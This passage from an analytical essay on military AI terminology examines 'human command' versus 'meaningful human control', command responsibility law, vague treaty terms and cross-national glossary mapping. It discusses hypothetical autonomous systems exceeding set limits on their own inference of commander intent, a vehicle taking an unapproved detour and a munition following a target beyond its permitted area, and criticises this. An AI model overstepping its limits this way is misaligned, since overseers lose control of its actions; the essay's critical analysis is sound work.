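Hepworth and colleagues instead base "command" on *mission command*, a practice in many Western armed forces in which a commander sets a mission's purpose and limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. They want to treat autonomous machines in a similar way. They define meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees the system and can intervene. They argue that such supervision wastes the benefits of autonomy and gives an enemy a radio link to attack.

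Their fictional example is an uncrewed vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier. It offers three routes, and the commander chooses a partly covered one, telling the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour adds 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway because the commander wanted to save the soldier's life. The commander approves the detour after the vehicle has started on it.

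The researchers present this as a success, and for an ambulance it probably is. But the order they wrote was ambiguous, even though they specialise in this terminology. It requires the vehicle to notify the commander above 5%, which could mean that the vehicle may continue once it has sent a message. Elsewhere, the researchers describe 5% as the limit of what the commander allowed and the detour as originally unapproved. A tester who read the order literally might pass the vehicle, while one who treated 5% as a limit might fail it.

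The proposal changes less than it seems to while the machine stays within its limits. The NATO exploratory team's description of control already includes limits that people set beforehand, so a vehicle that adds 3% to its journey within those limits is under human control without any new term. The term "command" adds to that description only when the machine exceeds a limit because it infers that its commander would want it to.

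Suppose the vehicle is instead a munition searching for a rocket launcher, and it loses contact at the edge of its permitted area. It might infer that the commander would want it to follow the launcher into the next village. The machine's judgement would then replace the limit that made the attack acceptable. An army could adopt human command for evacuation and still forbid weapons to exceed their limits, but it would need to state this explicitly, because the term "human command" doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

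Replacing a standard of control with a standard of command would also change testing. A test team would have to check whether the system understood what the commander meant, rather than whether a person was able to stop it. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far measured shared understanding only from the human side, with questionnaires about how well people understand the machine, and have not defined what it would mean for the machine to understand them. A team could compare the choices the commander and the vehicle make in the same fifty situations, but the two might still choose differently in an important situation that the team didn't test.

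The proposal is also less general than its supporters suggest. They recommend human command for all military AI, but they also say it requires a high degree of autonomy. The Harpy cannot interpret anyone's intentions, so a ministry would still need another standard for it.

### Words the law already uses

In the HCSS policy note *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, the lawyer Kgomosotho (2025) objects to loose uses of "commander". The legal doctrine of command responsibility assumes that subordinates are people. It makes a superior criminally liable for crimes committed by subordinates under the superior's effective control if the superior knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

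Hepworth and colleagues would give robots the equivalent of a rank, and Devitt explicitly uses "responsibility" to mean command responsibility. If an armed robot killed villagers, a prosecutor relying on that doctrine would have to show that a subordinate had committed a crime. A machine can't commit a crime, so the case could fail even if the officer had been reckless. Kgomosotho would instead examine the individual responsibility of whoever used or programmed the machine.

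Supporters of human command can reply that they want people to remain accountable, and that an officer who leads a unit is its commander in law whatever equipment it has. That is true of the officer, but it is less clear whether a private who directs four robots and has no authority over any human is a commander in law. A manual could prevent the confusion by stating that "commanding" a machine does not create a command relationship under criminal law.

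Kgomosotho also objects to "unintended engagements", a term in the American directive on autonomous weapons. The directive aims to minimise such engagements, but the law of war prohibits all indiscriminate attacks. Kgomosotho argues that most or all unintended engagements would be indiscriminate attacks, so the softer term makes unlawful acts look like technical faults.

The worry about soft language is reasonable, but the two terms don't cover the same events. The Patriot crew that hit the British Tornado didn't intend to hit a friendly aircraft, but it aimed at one specific object, and few lawyers would call the attack indiscriminate. Safety engineers need a word for such an event. They also have to work with probabilities, because no number of trials can prove that a weapon will never make a mistake. An incident report could use the engineering term and leave whether the attack was lawful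 to a separate legal finding.

The note's main recommendation is to keep to the language of ratified treaties. This would protect established rules, but treaties have no word for the time an operator needs to cancel an engagement. They also do not bind all the allies equally, since the United States is not a party to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Kgomosotho accepts that new terms can be legitimate after enough scrutiny, and cites the long argument over "meaningful human control" as an example of how states should examine them.

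There is also a dispute about who has the power to set the terms. Kgomosotho warns that the countries leading in military AI introduce terms that other states later have to treat as agreed language. CSET lists one consistent set of US government terms abroad as an advantage of its proposal. Allies may welcome this, but a country with little influence over NIST would have to use definitions it had no part in writing.

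### Words left open, and definitions that age

Diplomats often leave a word vague to get agreement, but lawyers also do it so that courts can apply the law to situations its drafters did not foresee. The 1977 protocol requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify their targets. If the drafters had instead listed the checks available at the time, the list would not have included looking at an online map that marks a building as a school. The word "feasible" covers that check without an amendment to the treaty.

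This is a convincing reason to keep "feasible" in the treaty, but it is no reason to keep it in a purchase contract. A ministry can put in the contract a dated list of map databases that targeting software must consult, and add sources later. If the list goes out of date, the officer's wider legal duty still applies.

Definitions of human control can become outdated within months. By September, the Geneva experts' group had changed the phrase that Hepworth and colleagues quote from it in their 2026 paper. Changes in technology can also make a definition outdated. Prestes et al. point out that a rule defining AI as software that learns from its user's data would miss AI systems that don't learn. A glossary therefore needs dates and version numbers, and a test report should state which version its writers used. Otherwise, a correction to the glossary could change the meaning of an old certificate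 without anyone noticing.

A fixed definition can also encourage manufacturers to do the minimum. If a contract defines sufficient time as nine seconds, a manufacturer may deliver nine because that is enough to get paid, even if it has a design that would give operators fourteen at almost no extra cost. A vaguer term might let the buyer argue for more time, though the manufacturer might equally argue for less.

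Safety engineers have a partial answer, which some speakers at the May webinar mentioned. Under the principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a manufacturer that meets a threshold must still make further improvements unless their cost is out of proportion to the benefit. Nine seconds would then be the minimum, and the manufacturer would have to explain why it did not provide fourteen. "Reasonably practicable" is also open to interpretation, but it would apply only above a fixed minimum. The panellists noted that nobody has yet worked out acceptable risk thresholds for military AI.

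### Mapping national terms

Countries can also keep their own definitions and record how those definitions relate. American and Chinese experts have tried something like this in an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run since 2019. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the two teams decided to build parallel glossaries, one by each side, so that each could understand what the other meant.

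The apparent Chinese counterpart, from Tsinghua CISS, states that humans should "retain the necessary capability to intervene" when intelligent weapons reach relatively high levels of autonomy. An American official could learn from that entry where the two sides differ, because the US delegate in Geneva argued that intervening in a weapon's operation is sometimes not feasible. Neither side had to change its position to reveal this difference. But "necessary" is no more precise than "appropriate", and the experts did not speak for their governments.

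For allies, a useful map would also state how two terms relate and what a reader should ask before treating them as equivalent. Some entries might look like this:

| Term | Nearest counterpart | Relation | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (US) | "Context-appropriate human involvement" (UK) | The British term is wider and includes investigations after an attack | Who acted before or during the attack? |
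| "Autonomous weapon system" (US) | "Fully autonomous weapon" (UK) | The American term includes weapons that Britain would not count | Can the weapon select and engage targets once activated? |
| "Unintended engagement" (US) | "Indiscriminate attack" (law of war) | They overlap, but neither includes the other | What did the weapon hit, and what had people aimed it at? |

Such a map would avoid several of the objections because it would leave legal terms unchanged, let national policies stay flexible, and not require every ally to accept one definition. It could also help countries that set their own pass marks share test measurements, because it would show which national claim each measurement supports.

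If each of NATO's 32 members mapped its terms to every other member's, they would need 496 maps, one for each pair (32 × 31 ÷ 2). If each instead mapped its terms to one common reference, 32 maps would be enough. The reference could consist of plain statements that a tester can check, such as "an operator can cancel the engagement after launch" or "a commander approved the area". It would not have to define how much control is sufficient. The six NATO dimensions would be a reasonable starting list, and an ontology could put the statements into a form that computers can compare.

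Someone would have to maintain the maps. If the United States changes its directive, an outdated entry could mislead an ally more than no entry. NATO's terminology staff could perhaps host the collection, and each country would be responsible for updating its own part.

A map also can't define a term that a government has left undefined. The American entry for "appropriate levels of human judgment" would have to note that the directive doesn't define the phrase. A Norwegian buyer who saw this would know to ask for the test conditions and raw results before accepting an American certificate.
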